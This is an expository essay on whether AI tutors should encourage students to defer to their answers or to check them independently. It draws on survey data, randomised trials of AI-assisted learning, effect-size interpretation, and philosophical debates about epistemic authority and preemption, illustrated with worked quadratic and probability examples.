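# Should AI Tutors Cultivate Student Deference or Epistemic Autonomy?

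## What is the choice between deference and epistemic autonomy?

An AI tutor is any AI system that someone uses to learn, whether a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or a dedicated teaching product. Such use is now common. In the latest round of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, 46% of students in OECD countries said they use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn (OECD, *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, September 2026). Stephenson and Armstrong's *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (2026) found that 94% of the 1,054 British undergraduates surveyed use generative AI for assessed work.

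An AI tutor can present itself as an authority whose answer settles the matter, or as a source that students should question and check. Deference is the habit of accepting the tutor's answers as settled, and epistemic autonomy is the habit of questioning and checking them ("epistemic" means "related to knowledge").

### Four replies to one equation

Suppose a student asks an AI tutor to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The tutor could reply "2 and 3" and stop. It could show the full working by explaining that 2 and 3 multiply to 6 and add up to 5, so the equation can be rewritten as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, and that x must be 2 or 3 because a product is zero only when one of its factors is zero. It could offer only a hint by asking which two numbers multiply to 6 and add up to 5. Or it could give the answer and suggest that the student check it by putting each number back into the equation to see whether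 the left side equals zero.

The tutor is making two choices in these replies: how much of the reasoning to do, and how much authority to claim for its answers. Ranking the replies on a single line, from the bare answer as the worst to the hint as the best, confuses the two. The full working does all the reasoning, but the student can go through it line by line and object to any step. If it comes with advice to check the answer by substitution, she can also overrule it. The hint leaves the factoring to her, but if she comes back with "2 and 3" and the tutor replies "Correct!", the tutor has still decided whether she was right. After a year with a tutor like that, she may be good at factoring but never have checked an answer for herself.

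A tutor's authority also depends on the student, who has to grant it. In *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?*, a position paper on AI and critical thinking, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) argue that students often accept a chatbot's output because its tone is conversational, articulate and somewhat authoritative. If they are right, that tone works against any small-print warning below the output about possible mistakes.

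Substitution is a good check because the student can do it without relying on the tutor. For x = 2 the left side is 4 − 10 + 6 = 0, and for x = 3 it is 9 − 15 + 6 = 0. If the tutor had answered 2 and 4, the student would have worked out 16 − 20 + 6 = 2 and known that 4 was wrong, even if she couldn't solve a quadratic herself. But if the tutor had answered only 2, the answer would have passed the check, and she would have missed the other solution unless she knew that a quadratic can have two. The check also helps only if students use it, and students working with an error-prone tutor miss most of its mistakes.

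A student who asks what caused the First World War can't check the answer by substituting it back in, as she could with the solution to an equation. She can look up a date in seconds. She can also search a library catalogue for a book the tutor cites, which is worth doing because AI systems have invented academic references, misquoted sources and presented disputed claims as settled, as the OECD's education director points out (Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*). But a real book may not support the claim. To judge whether German war plans mattered more than the system of alliances, she can only compare historians, and she has to decide whether to trust each of them too. A student who asks whether the governess in Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* really sees ghosts has much the same problem, though she can consult the text itself. The difficulty of checking doesn't depend only on the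 school subject, since a novice may be as unable to check a long proof as a theory of the war's origins. Still, the time students need to check an answer can range from thirty seconds to an afternoon.

Across the OECD, 83% of students agreed that one should confirm information from a single source in other reliable sources before accepting it. Schleicher takes this as a sign that most students do carry out checks, which is a generous reading because they only agreed with a statement in a questionnaire.

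### Deferring, and deciding when to defer

Deference means believing something because a source says so, without settling it by one's own reasoning. A student defers if she just reads the answer "2 and 3" and believes it, but not if she follows the factoring and sees why it must be right, even if she would never have found the answer alone.

Whether it is sensible to defer depends a good deal on the source. An epistemic authority is a source that is much better placed than a given person to find the truth about a subject, and can help that person find it. Whether a source is an authority therefore depends on both the person and the subject. A girl who has done a year of algebra may be an authority on quadratics only for her younger brother. A chatbot that is reliable on quadratics may be unreliable on the history of her town. Philosophers disagree about how far a person should defer to an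 authority. Some hold a view they call preemption, which is that the authority's verdict should completely replace the person's own reasons on the question.

Epistemic autonomy is the ability and readiness to govern one's own beliefs by reasons. It leaves room for relying on other people, which everyone must do because nobody can verify most of what they know. People accept their own date of birth on the word of their parents and a certificate. A chemist trusts the maker of her scales, the compilers of her reference tables and many colleagues whose experiments she will never repeat. Someone who refused to believe anything she hadn't verified would know very little, and it is hard to see how she would govern her beliefs any better. Slogans about autonomy can obscure this. Favero and colleagues, for example, open their paper with Kant's call to have the courage to use one's own reason, which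 is easy to hear as a demand to work everything out alone.

Autonomy has to include deciding whom to trust, on what, and when to stop. An autonomous student may defer often. Unlike a merely compliant student, she could give a reason for deferring and would notice when that reason no longer held, for example when the tutor contradicted itself or the conversation moved from algebra to yesterday's news. The dispute about AI tutors is over which of these habits their replies encourage.

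Researchers mostly measure mistaken trust. Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 undergraduates 14 programming problems, each with a chatbot's suggestion for solving it. Six of the suggestions contained deliberate errors and eight were sound. A student's overreliance was the share of flawed suggestions she followed, and her under-reliance was the share of sound ones she rejected. Someone who accepted everything would have an overreliance of 100% and an under-reliance of zero, and someone who rejected everything would have the reverse. A warning that only makes students more suspicious of every suggestion therefore reduces overreliance but increases under-reliance.

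These measures track deference only roughly, because they record whether the student made the right choice but not her reasons. A student who accepts a sound suggestion after testing it gets the same score as one who accepts it blindly.

### Doing well with help, and learning

While a student is using an AI tutor, her results are partly the tutor's, so it is hard to tell whether the tutor is good for her.

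Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before chatbots. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer to new situations. Performance is what can be observed during practice or straight after it, and it fluctuates. Either can occur without much of the other. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food at the end of the maze until day 11, and up to then made as many errors as rats that never found any. Once the food appeared, their errors dropped almost at once to about the level of rats that had found food there every day. They had been learning the maze all along, but their performance had not shown it. Soderstrom and Bjork add that people often learn the most under the conditions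 in which they make the most errors in practice. This makes it hard to judge a tutor by how smoothly the homework goes.

With AI, the worry is the opposite, that students get good results but learn little. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, complain that research on the subject often blurs the difference between performance and learning. Their example is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 69 studies to measure how ChatGPT and similar tools affect student learning. It reported a large gain in academic performance, but Yan and colleagues suspect that most of this was immediate success at the task.

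The remedy is to test the student without the AI. The student with the quadratic, for example, might solve x² − 7x + 12 = 0 on paper a week later. Such a test can reverse the conclusion drawn from assisted work. In a trial with roughly 1,000 participants, Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the students with GPT-4 did 48% better than the comparison group in practice, then 17% worse in an exam without it.

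Students' own impressions are not a reliable measure of how much they have learned. Favero and colleagues cite an experiment by Deslauriers and co-workers in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less.

### How to read a trial

Test scores can still mislead when students choose whether to use AI, because the scores reflect both AI's effect on students and differences between those who use it and those who don't. In PISA 2025, students who did not use chatbots for tasks such as summarising a text or drafting an assignment scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did, a gap of roughly a year of schooling. Schleicher warns against concluding that AI caused the gap, because struggling students may be the ones who turn to it. In Thailand and Macao, the gap ran the other way, and students who had AI draft text for them weekly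 or daily scored 24 and 21 points higher than their classmates. Across the OECD, students who used AI once or twice a week "to help me learn" did about as well as those who never did.

A randomised trial separates the two. Researchers choose at random who gets the tutor, so the groups start out alike except for chance differences, and any gap at the end larger than chance would produce must come from the tutor. Schleicher says that few countries would give a new vaccine to millions of children without such trials, while schools adopt new technology at scale with far less scrutiny.

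Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, ran a trial with 211 undergraduates. Each student drew one of three unfamiliar topics (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and had up to 35 minutes to study it and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in one computer lab could use any generative AI, students in a parallel lab could use none, and the labs were assigned at random. Everyone then took a test without AI and returned about a week later for another test and another essay, also without AI. Graders rated the AI group's first essays higher, but AI could have written part of those, so they are poor evidence of learning, and the tests are better evidence. On the first test, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points above the other group's average of 56.3%. On the second, it scored 3.9 points above the other group's average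 of 50%.

Percentage points do not travel well from one test to another. Seven points is a lot where everyone scores about the same and not much where scores range widely. Researchers therefore divide the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are:

effect in SD = (average with the tutor − average without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

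Contractor and Reyes report a lead of 0.28 SD on the first test and 0.21 SD a week later. One SD works out to about 26 points on the first test and about 19 on the second, so the lead nearly halved in points but shrank by only a quarter in SD. A gain of 0.2 SD moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and a gain of 0.28 SD to about the 61st.

Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, offers a benchmark for judging whether that effect is large. He collected 1,942 effects from 747 randomised trials of school programmes, all measured on standardised achievement tests. The median was 0.10 SD, and he proposes calling 0.20 SD or more large. An older convention, still widely used, calls 0.2 small, but it rests on a handful of laboratory studies from the 1960s. By fifth grade, children gain about 0.40 SD or less in a school year. At that rate,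 the pooled effect of 0.7 SD in the meta-analysis that Yan and colleagues criticise would amount to nearly two years of school, which is itself a reason to suspect that it measures something other than learning.

The 0.28 SD should also be discounted. Kraft finds larger effects on narrow tests close to what students have just studied and on tests given immediately afterward, and the first test here was five multiple-choice questions on the previous half hour's topic. With roughly a hundred students in each group, chance could shift the estimate by a tenth of an SD or more in either direction, so the apparent fading over the week may be due to chance. However, these are effects of being allowed to use AI, and about 30% of the students allowed to use it did not. If permission made no difference to them, the gain among actual users was nearer 0.4 SD.

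The comparison group matters as much as the arithmetic. In this trial, students in that group had an introductory reading and could look up any traditional source. A result for a tutor that gives only hints would mean something different if the comparison students had a textbook than if they had a chatbot that gave them the answers.

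## When is it rational to let an authority's answer replace one's own reasoning?

The best-known case for outright deference comes from Raz, a philosopher of law writing about governments. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks whether anything could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He had answered twenty years earlier, in *The Morality of Freedom*, that authority is a service. Someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following her directives than by working out for yourself what those reasons require. A fire officer who orders people down the east staircase provides this service, since they want to get out alive and she knows where the fire is.

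Raz added that a legitimate directive preempts the person's own weighing of the question. Someone who weighs the fire officer's order against her hunch that the west staircase is quicker misunderstands the officer's role.

Linda Zagzebski extended preemption from action to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) restates the position that the justification for letting an authority's belief replace a person's own reasons is her careful judgment that she is more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work the matter out herself. A review of *Epistemic Authority* explains that the reason she gets from the authority is also independent of content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, she would have had reason to believe that.

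A person can let an authority's answer replace her own reasons and still remember them. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018), which rejects this view of deference, explains it with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who stops because the law requires it still knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket is expensive, but she doesn't weigh those facts in deciding to stop.

Zagzebski denies that people give up their autonomy by believing on authority. She argues that conscientious self-government requires such belief. On this view, a student who can see that her tutor is far more reliable than she is but still prefers her own guess is governing her beliefs badly.

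Authority works differently for belief than for action. A law can create a reason to drive on the left where none existed before, but a tutor can't make 2 and 3 the solutions of an equation by announcing them. Keren concludes in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) that an epistemic authority can only pass on good reasons it already has. If the tutor has no good grounds for its answer, a student who defers to it gets none either.

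### The track-record argument

Raz's main argument for preemption uses the example of deciding whether to sell some shares. Suppose all you know about a financial adviser is that she makes the right choice more often than you do. You could make up your own mind first and then give her view some extra weight whenever the two of you differ. This will lead you to side with her in some disagreements and keep your own view in others. You will make mistakes as rarely as she does when you side with her, but more often when you don't. Overall, you will therefore do better than you would alone but worse than she does, and you can match her record only by following her every time.

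Some numbers make the argument easier to judge. Take a set of 100 yes-or-no questions such as "Is 91 a prime number?", half of which have the answer yes. The student is right 60% of the time and the tutor 95%. Their errors are independent, so the questions that defeat the tutor are no harder for the student than the rest. On average, the results look like this:

| | Tutor right | Tutor wrong |
|---|---|---|
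| Student right | 57 | 3 |
| Student wrong | 38 | 2 |

The two agree on 59 questions. These include the two questions that both get wrong, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. They disagree on the other 41, and the tutor is right on 38 of those, or about 93%.

A student who always defers gets 95 right. One who tosses a coin at each disagreement averages 77.5, which is the 57 that she and the tutor both get right plus half of the 41 on which they disagree. One who sides with the tutor in three disagreements out of four gets about 86. If anything, Raz understated how often people are wrong when they hold out. He wrote that their rate of mistakes in those cases stays at its usual level, but this student's rises from 40% to 93%, because she relies on her own answer only where a better judge thinks it is wrong.

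The result doesn't depend on the errors being independent. If the tutor was wrong only on questions that the student also got wrong, the tutor and student would disagree 35 times, and the tutor would be right every time. If the tutor was wrong only where she was right, they would disagree 45 times, and the tutor would be right in 40 of them, or 89%.

Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments on rats, which Lackey recounts. A green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light the rest, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on about 75% of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Like the student with the coin, they would be right more often if they always chose the likelier option.

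### Weighing usually gives the same answer

On the total evidence view, the rival to preemption, an authority's verdict is one strong reason to weigh together with one's own. The track-record argument counts against this view only if people weigh those reasons badly. Lackey points out that people would do as well as the rats if they kept all their own reasons but always treated the authority's word as strong enough to outweigh them.

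In the example, a student who weighs both answers correctly sides with the tutor whenever they disagree. The odds that her own answer is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and the odds for the tutor's are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. When the answers differ, she divides 19 by 1.5 and gets odds of about 12.7 to 1 that the tutor is right, which is the 93% from the table. She therefore scores 95, the same as the student who defers without weighing anything.

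The two students differ only in how sure they are. The one who defers is 95% sure of every answer. The one who weighs is 97% sure when she and the tutor agree and 93% sure when they don't, which matches how often the tutor is right in each case. This gives weighing a small advantage.

Their answers differ only when the student has evidence stronger than 19 to 1. Lackey suggests policies that would exploit these cases, such as following the authority unless one is certain that it is wrong, or unless one knows that it is. The first policy helps only if the student's certainty is more reliable than the tutor. Suppose she feels certain about ten of the hundred questions and uses her own answers on those. Her expected score rises from 95 to 95.5 if she is right on all ten, but falls to 94.5 if she is right on nine.

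Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, doubts that it is usually rational to let an authority's answer replace one's own reasoning. Following Thomas Grundmann, he observes that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, and adds that their certainty that an expert is mistaken often comes from their ignorance of the subject. A policy of deferring except on what one *knows* can't go wrong in the same way, but it is hard to follow because the person deferring can't easily tell knowing from merely feeling sure.

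### What an independent check adds

Suppose a tutor answers 95 of every 100 questions correctly, and a student has a check that catches nine in ten of the tutor's wrong answers and never rejects a right one. On average, the check catches 4.5 of the five wrong answers and misses 0.5. If the questions are yes-or-no, ruling out one answer establishes the other, so the student gets 99.5 right. If the questions are open, she learns only that the tutor's answer was wrong, so she finishes with 95 right answers, 4.5 unanswered questions and 0.5 wrong answers.

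However carefully the student weighed her own leaning against the tutor's answers, she could not get more than 95 of the 100 right, because her leaning was a poor detector of mistakes. It conflicted with three of the tutor's five wrong answers, but also with 38 of its 95 right ones. A good check raises few false alarms. If a check let her correct 4.5 of the five wrong answers on average but also rejected one in twenty of the right ones, overruling the tutor at every alarm would lose her 4.75 right answers, and she would do better not to check. She could still use the alarm as a reason to look again.

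The check also has to work without the tutor, as substitution does for the quadratic. If the tutor says that 91 is prime, it may only repeat the mistake when asked "Are you sure?" Dividing 91 by 7 gives 13, which shows that 91 is not prime.

Preemption may not leave room for this kind of checking. Keren, who accepts preemption but rejects Zagzebski's argument for it, thinks that trusting someone involves seeing a reason not to take certain precautions. Parents who trust a babysitter don't install cameras, and someone who trusts a thinker doesn't go through all the available evidence just in case. By that standard, the student who divides by seven to check the answer doesn't quite trust her tutor.

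A tutor's authority can be very narrow. The tutor is much better than the student at deciding whether a number is prime, but it may be no better than she is at dividing 91 by 7. If so, she is not a novice on that question and has no authority to defer to. Preemption, the rule that an authority's answer replaces one's own reasoning, is most plausible when applied to her hunches about primes. It is less plausible when applied to a division she has completed.

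### The option of having no opinion

Keren has another objection to borrowing an argument about shares. An investor either sells or doesn't, but a person deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. A person who suspends judgment in some of the cases where she and the expert disagree can have a lower error rate than the expert.

The table supports him. If the student believes only what she and the tutor agree on, she ends up with 57 true beliefs and two false ones, compared with 95 and five if she always defers. But she avoids three errors by giving up 38 true beliefs, which is worthwhile only if a false belief is more than 12 times as bad as a true one is good. That might hold for the dose of a medicine, but hardly for homework.

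Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too. If it says the evidence is inconclusive, the person should defer to that as well, and her record will again be better. This reply works for an authority that admits when it doesn't know, but a student whose tutor always gives an answer has to decide for herself when to suspend judgment.

An authority can also be more reliable than the student and still be too unreliable to believe. Keren imagines Al, who is very likely to get a certain question wrong, and Sue, a second-year student who is slightly less likely to. Sue's word is the best Al has, but it doesn't justify him in believing her. In the handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) adds that the gap in reliability has to be substantial, so someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

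### Throwing away one's own grounds

Preemption has its oddest consequences when the authority and the student agree. If a student factors x² − 5x + 6 correctly and the tutor then gives the same answer, Zagzebski's view implies that she should now believe it only because the tutor does, even though she already had a proof. Jäger had complained about such cases earlier, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), which calls the view a "Hobbesian approach" to authority. If the tutor later turns out to be unreliable, her belief is more likely to survive if it also rests on her own proof. Raz's own theory is milder because a directive displaces only the reasons against it, so people can still refrain from murder because it is wrong, even when a law forbids it.

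Constantin and Grundmann give the most careful defence of preemption in their workshop paper *Epistemic Authority*. They argue that an authority's belief gives a layperson an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence without being evidence for the opposite conclusion. For example, learning that a red lamp is shining on a wall removes your reason to think the wall is red, though it may still be red. Similarly, a layperson who learns what an authority believes has reason to think that the belief comes from a better evaluation of the same evidence she was relying on, so she should stop using that evidence directly.

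Hexsel uses a proof by contradiction to set out the argument that a layperson should give her own evidence no weight once she has an authority's answer. If she gives it any weight, her degree of confidence will differ from the authority's. But she has reason to believe that the authority is better at both collecting and evaluating evidence. She would therefore be choosing a degree of confidence that she has reason to think is less accurate than the authority's, which is irrational when she could adopt the authority's instead. Hexsel keeps Constantin and Grundmann's two limits on the claim, which covers only evidence that belongs to the authority's field and that the layperson has no reason to think the authority has ignored.

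This argument seems to conflict with the worked example, in which the student who weighed the tutor's answer against her own reasoning had the more accurate confidence. The two cases differ in what the tutor has already taken into account. If the student's errors are independent of the tutor's, her leaning is new information, and agreeing with the tutor should make her more confident. Suppose instead that the tutor has already allowed for everything behind her leaning, such as the fact that 91 is odd and doesn't end in 5. The tutor would then be right 95% of the time whether or not she agreed, so her opinion would add nothing. (They would agree on about 61 questions in 100, so the frequency of their disagreements wouldn't look unusual.) Constantin and Grundmann are therefore right about students whose evidence the tutor already has, though their critics are right about other students.

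### More data or better reasoning

Philosophers who study belief in terms of probability have a formal version of this distinction. According to Adam Elga in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), to treat someone as an expert on a claim H is to follow this rule:

your probability for H, given that the expert's probability for H is x = x

One rule of deference is to adopt the authority's probability as your own. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80%, so do you. The rule fails when you know something relevant that the forecaster doesn't, such as that it is already raining. Elga therefore describes a weaker form of deference, to what he calls a guru, in which you adopt the probability the guru would have after learning what you know.

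In *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance* (2004), Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expert who deserve deference. A database expert has more information than you do. If that information includes everything you know, you can adopt the expert's opinion as it stands. An analyst expert is better than you at working out what evidence supports, but may lack some of the evidence you have, so you should defer to the expert's judgment about what your evidence supports.

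A tutor can reason very well and still lack a fact that changes the answer. Suppose a student's exercise sheet specifies that x must be greater than 2, but she leaves this out when she types in the equation. The tutor correctly solves the equation it was given and answers "2 and 3", but the restriction rules out 2. She should tell the tutor about the restriction before deferring to its answer, but she doesn't need to solve the equation herself. The formal rule is harder to apply than this example suggests, because a reply such as "2 and 3" comes with no probability attached, and the student has to estimate one from what she knows of the tutor's record.

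### Being locked in

So far the student has known how reliable her tutor is, but Lackey's most serious objections concern people who misjudge an authority's reliability. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that she will do better by believing what her community believes than by thinking for herself. She bases that judgment on beliefs she got from the community. The more insular the group, the more easily its teachings survive its members' reflection. Lackey argues that, on Zagzebski's account, such a person's beliefs are rational.

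Zagzebski, in a passage Lackey quotes, answers with the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. The patient trusts her belief that nobody should take so many pills more than her judgment that the doctor is a good guide, so she may stop regarding him as an authority. But as long as she does regard him as one, his word preempts her own reasoning, which means it replaces her reasons instead of being weighed against them. Lackey finds this unsatisfying for two reasons. First, many people keep treating someone as an authority even after that person makes claims that should have ended their trust. Second, to notice that 4,000 pills is an absurd dose, the patient has to weigh the instruction against what she already knows about medicine, which preemption was supposed to rule out.

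Grundmann tries to meet the objection in *Preemptive Authority* (2021). He concedes that preemption doesn't let a layperson reject an expert's judgment just because it is outrageous, but he thinks this is right, since some outrageous judgments are true. A layperson can still reject some of them on grounds that don't require expertise in the field. Jäger lists three: other authorities disagree, the supposed authority has made a mistake in logic, or the claim implies something false in another field. A student can use some of these grounds against a tutor. Even if she can't judge its account of the French Revolution, she can notice that it has dated the same event to two different years.

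Lackey asks what a person should do when authorities contradict each other, if the word of each is supposed to displace everything else. Suppose the student has a second tutor who is also right 95% of the time and whose errors are independent of the first tutor's. The tutors agree on 90.5 questions in 100 and are both wrong on only one in 400. On the other 9.5, their answers give her no reason to favor either tutor, so her own leaning, which is right 60% of the time, is the best evidence she has. She gets about 96 questions in 100 right overall if she uses it, but if she has set it aside, she can only suspend judgment when the tutors disagree. Two chatbots trained on much the same text would probably share many of their errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent tutors.

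Lackey also warns of "epistemic catastrophe" if people lose faith in an authority. Someone who has relied on one source for years has had no reason to collect other evidence, listen to opposing views or draw her own connections. If she then stops trusting the source, she has little else to rely on. A track record doesn't measure this risk, because it counts right answers while people still trust the authority.

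In a later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey discusses experts who abuse their position. One of her cases, as Hexsel recounts it, is a gynaecologist who assaulted thousands of patients over 30 years, using his medical expertise as cover. If his assurance that a procedure is standard replaces a patient's own reasons for doubt, she rationally must believe him. Hexsel replies that preemption applies to what an expert believes, and this man doesn't believe what he is saying. This defends the principle, but the patient has to use her own evidence to decide whether the expert is sincere.

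Lackey instead proposes treating every expert as an advisor, as jurors treat expert witnesses. Jurors hear testimony, often from both sides, and weigh it with the other evidence. An advisor offers reasons, answers objections and responds to the listener's concerns. Reliability still matters, but it is not the only thing that does. This model suits a tutor well, though Lackey's further claim that people can at least tell which expert explains things better is less reassuring when fluent explanations are so easy to produce.

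### Can an AI be an authority?

Zagzebski accepts that some machines can be authorities. A satellite navigation system can be authoritative for drivers because they do better by following it than by finding their own way. Obeying a human authority, unlike following a machine, means submitting to a person, and Zagzebski thinks this explains why human authority is stronger and why people worry about its effect on autonomy.

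More recent writers disagree over what else an authority needs. Some philosophers require it to have beliefs and to be able to communicate the reasons for its judgments, which may exclude AI. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald defends the idea that AI can be an authority. He takes a functional approach, on which an authority must be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange agrees in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), reasoning that the accounts that require beliefs must be wrong because some AI systems plainly serve as authorities already. This argument is not conclusive, since someone who holds such an account could reply that the systems only resemble authorities, as a reliable encyclopedia does.

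Lange then asks whether the outputs of such a system should preempt the user's own reasoning, and argues that AI strengthens the standard objections to preemption. A system with an excellent record looks infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Algorithms can shape what people see and believe without their noticing, which makes a corrupt environment harder to recognise than a bad human community. And many systems give a verdict without reasons, so a doctor who defers to one gives up her own reasons without getting any to replace them.

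The last point applies more to a program that reads scans than to a tutor, which can show its factoring line by line. Those lines may not reflect how the system reached its answer, but a student who can follow them needs only to see that they are valid.

Lange's own proposal is a version of the total evidence view. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated.
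- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers. Although this proposal is meant to reject preemption, it is very close to the version that Constantin and Grundmann defend. They too exempt evidence that the authority has ignored, and Grundmann accepts disagreement among authorities as a ground for rejecting a claim. The two camps would give a student nearly the same instructions. They still disagree about whether her own reasons keep some force while she is deferring, which affects how confident she should be and how much she has left to rely on if the tutor fails her.

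Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the conditions for deference. A system needs sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to notice when they have reason not to defer. He thinks narrow medical imaging tools come close if they have passed rigorous clinical validation and clinicians have a procedure for questioning odd results. Accuracy is less of an obstacle than when he wrote, at least in mathematics. He cites a 2024 survey in which AI still struggled with competition problems, but AI systems now prove research-level theorems. The other conditions depend on how people test and present a system, so a more capable model does not meet them by itself.

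*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) accepts the accuracy of AI systems but denies that they are experts. It draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities and character of the knower. In this tradition, an expert must stand in the right relation to understanding and exercise intellectual abilities, and the paper argues that AI systems do neither. It allows that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. This may help a radiologist, but it is less clear that it helps a beginner, who would need to contribute some ability of her own.

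In 2026, the philosopher Boisseau attacked the popular analogy between AI and human experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy is meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They also suggest that the categories "scientific instrument" and "expert" can overlap, and that AI may be a new kind of case that belongs to both.

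People test an instrument against known cases, and they ask an expert to explain her reasoning. Lackey describes an oncologist whose only basis for telling a patient that he has pancreatic cancer is a competent colleague's word. She hasn't seen the scans or heard the colleague's reasoning. The diagnosis is correct, and she may even know that it is, but Lackey thinks she is in no position to assert it as an expert because she couldn't explain it to the patient. A student can check an AI tutor in both ways, by trying it on problems whose answers she already has and by asking it to explain its answers.

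## Does the case for deference survive when the aim is to learn?

The track-record argument for deferring to an authority rests on how often deference yields the right answer, which is a sensible measure for a patient. In *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, Croce describes someone who asks a doctor for a cough remedy and learns that acid reflux is causing the cough. The patient can replace his own theory with the doctor's and get the help he came for, even if he could never diagnose the next cough himself.

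A student comes to a tutor to learn. Take the one who answered 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly on her own and 95 by always deferring to her tutor. If she only copied its answers, she will get about 60 right on the next hundred she faces alone. Suppose that relying on her own reasoning the first time would have meant 35 fewer right answers but raised her unaided score to 80. She would then get 20 more right on every later hundred she faces alone, making up the 35 after 175 questions. The figure of 80 is invented, but any such comparison depends on how many questions she will face without the tutor, and the track-record argument leaves that out.

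She doesn't have to give up the 35 answers either. Preemption, the rule that an authority's answer replaces one's own reasons, applies to what she believes, not to how she studies. She can attempt every question, write down her answer, and then accept the tutor's wherever the two differ. She then has 95 right answers and has also done the work. The case for deference therefore survives as advice about what to believe in the end, but deference is poor advice about how to study. The case also leaves open whether a student who has accepted the right answer understands it.

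### Can a tutor hand over understanding?

A student who reads "2 and 3" in a reliable tutor's reply may know the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 without understanding why they are the solutions. Many people feel that understanding is worth at least as much as knowledge and takes more sophistication, an intuition that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* calls common and plausible. The philosopher Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), ties understanding to a set of abilities that she calls cognitive control. Applied to the equation, they are roughly these:

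- following someone else's explanation of why the solutions are 2 and 3
- giving that explanation in one's own words
- getting from the factors (x − 2)(x − 3) to the solutions, and doing the same with other factors, such as (x − 1)(x − 4)
- getting from the solutions back to the factors that explain them, again for other equations too

The words "2 and 3" supply none of these. Hills and others conclude that understanding can't be passed on by testimony (on someone's word) the way a fact can.

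Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, doubts the arguments for this conclusion. He sets mathematics aside and uses everyday cases. Someone who comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog nibbling on a scrap of it understands why the pillow is destroyed, without effort or practice. Hazlett also thinks that abilities like those Hills lists are results of understanding, not what it consists of. For example, a person can predict what a climate policy would do because she understands why the climate is changing. And a single explanation can sometimes give someone a new ability. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge how well done meat is by comparing its firmness with that of the muscle below the thumb, which tightens as more fingertips touch the thumb, and they can do this on their first try.

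Sullivan, in *Understanding*, takes a position between the two. She accepts that understanding includes abilities such as constructing explanations, but argues that these are the same kind of ability people use in ordinary factual knowledge, rather than practical know-how.

Hazlett also discusses someone who knows that faulty wiring burned down a house but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Hazlett thinks it is about as natural to say that this person understands why the house burned down as to say that he doesn't. This person couldn't look at the wiring in his own house and say which parts were dangerous, and for a learner that matters more than whether we say he understands. He probably could if someone explained that a loose connection can get hot enough to ignite whatever is near it. Hazlett complains that philosophers picture testimony too simply, as one person asserting something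 and another believing it. People also explain things to each other, make comparisons and ask each other questions, and the listener can come to share the speaker's understanding.

Croce borrows a distinction from Kenneth Boyd that accounts for much of this disagreement. Understanding has an informational part, which a speaker can supply, and a grasping part, which the listener has to contribute by seeing how the pieces fit together. A listener with enough background only needs to make sense of the words. Grasping a difficult subject, such as the equations that describe how fluids flow, takes long effort and many abilities. So the same page of working may give understanding to a student who is comfortable with multiplication and almost none to one who isn't. The claim that nobody can hand over understanding is therefore too strong, but a tutor who gives only the answer conveys very little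 of it.

Understanding also comes in degrees, which a count of right answers doesn't capture. Croce takes three dimensions of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin: breadth, depth and significance. A student who explains the First World War only by German war plans broadens her understanding when she adds the system of alliances. She deepens it when she sees that the plans assumed a war against both France and Russia because those two countries were allies. To grasp significance, she also has to see which of these facts matter most.

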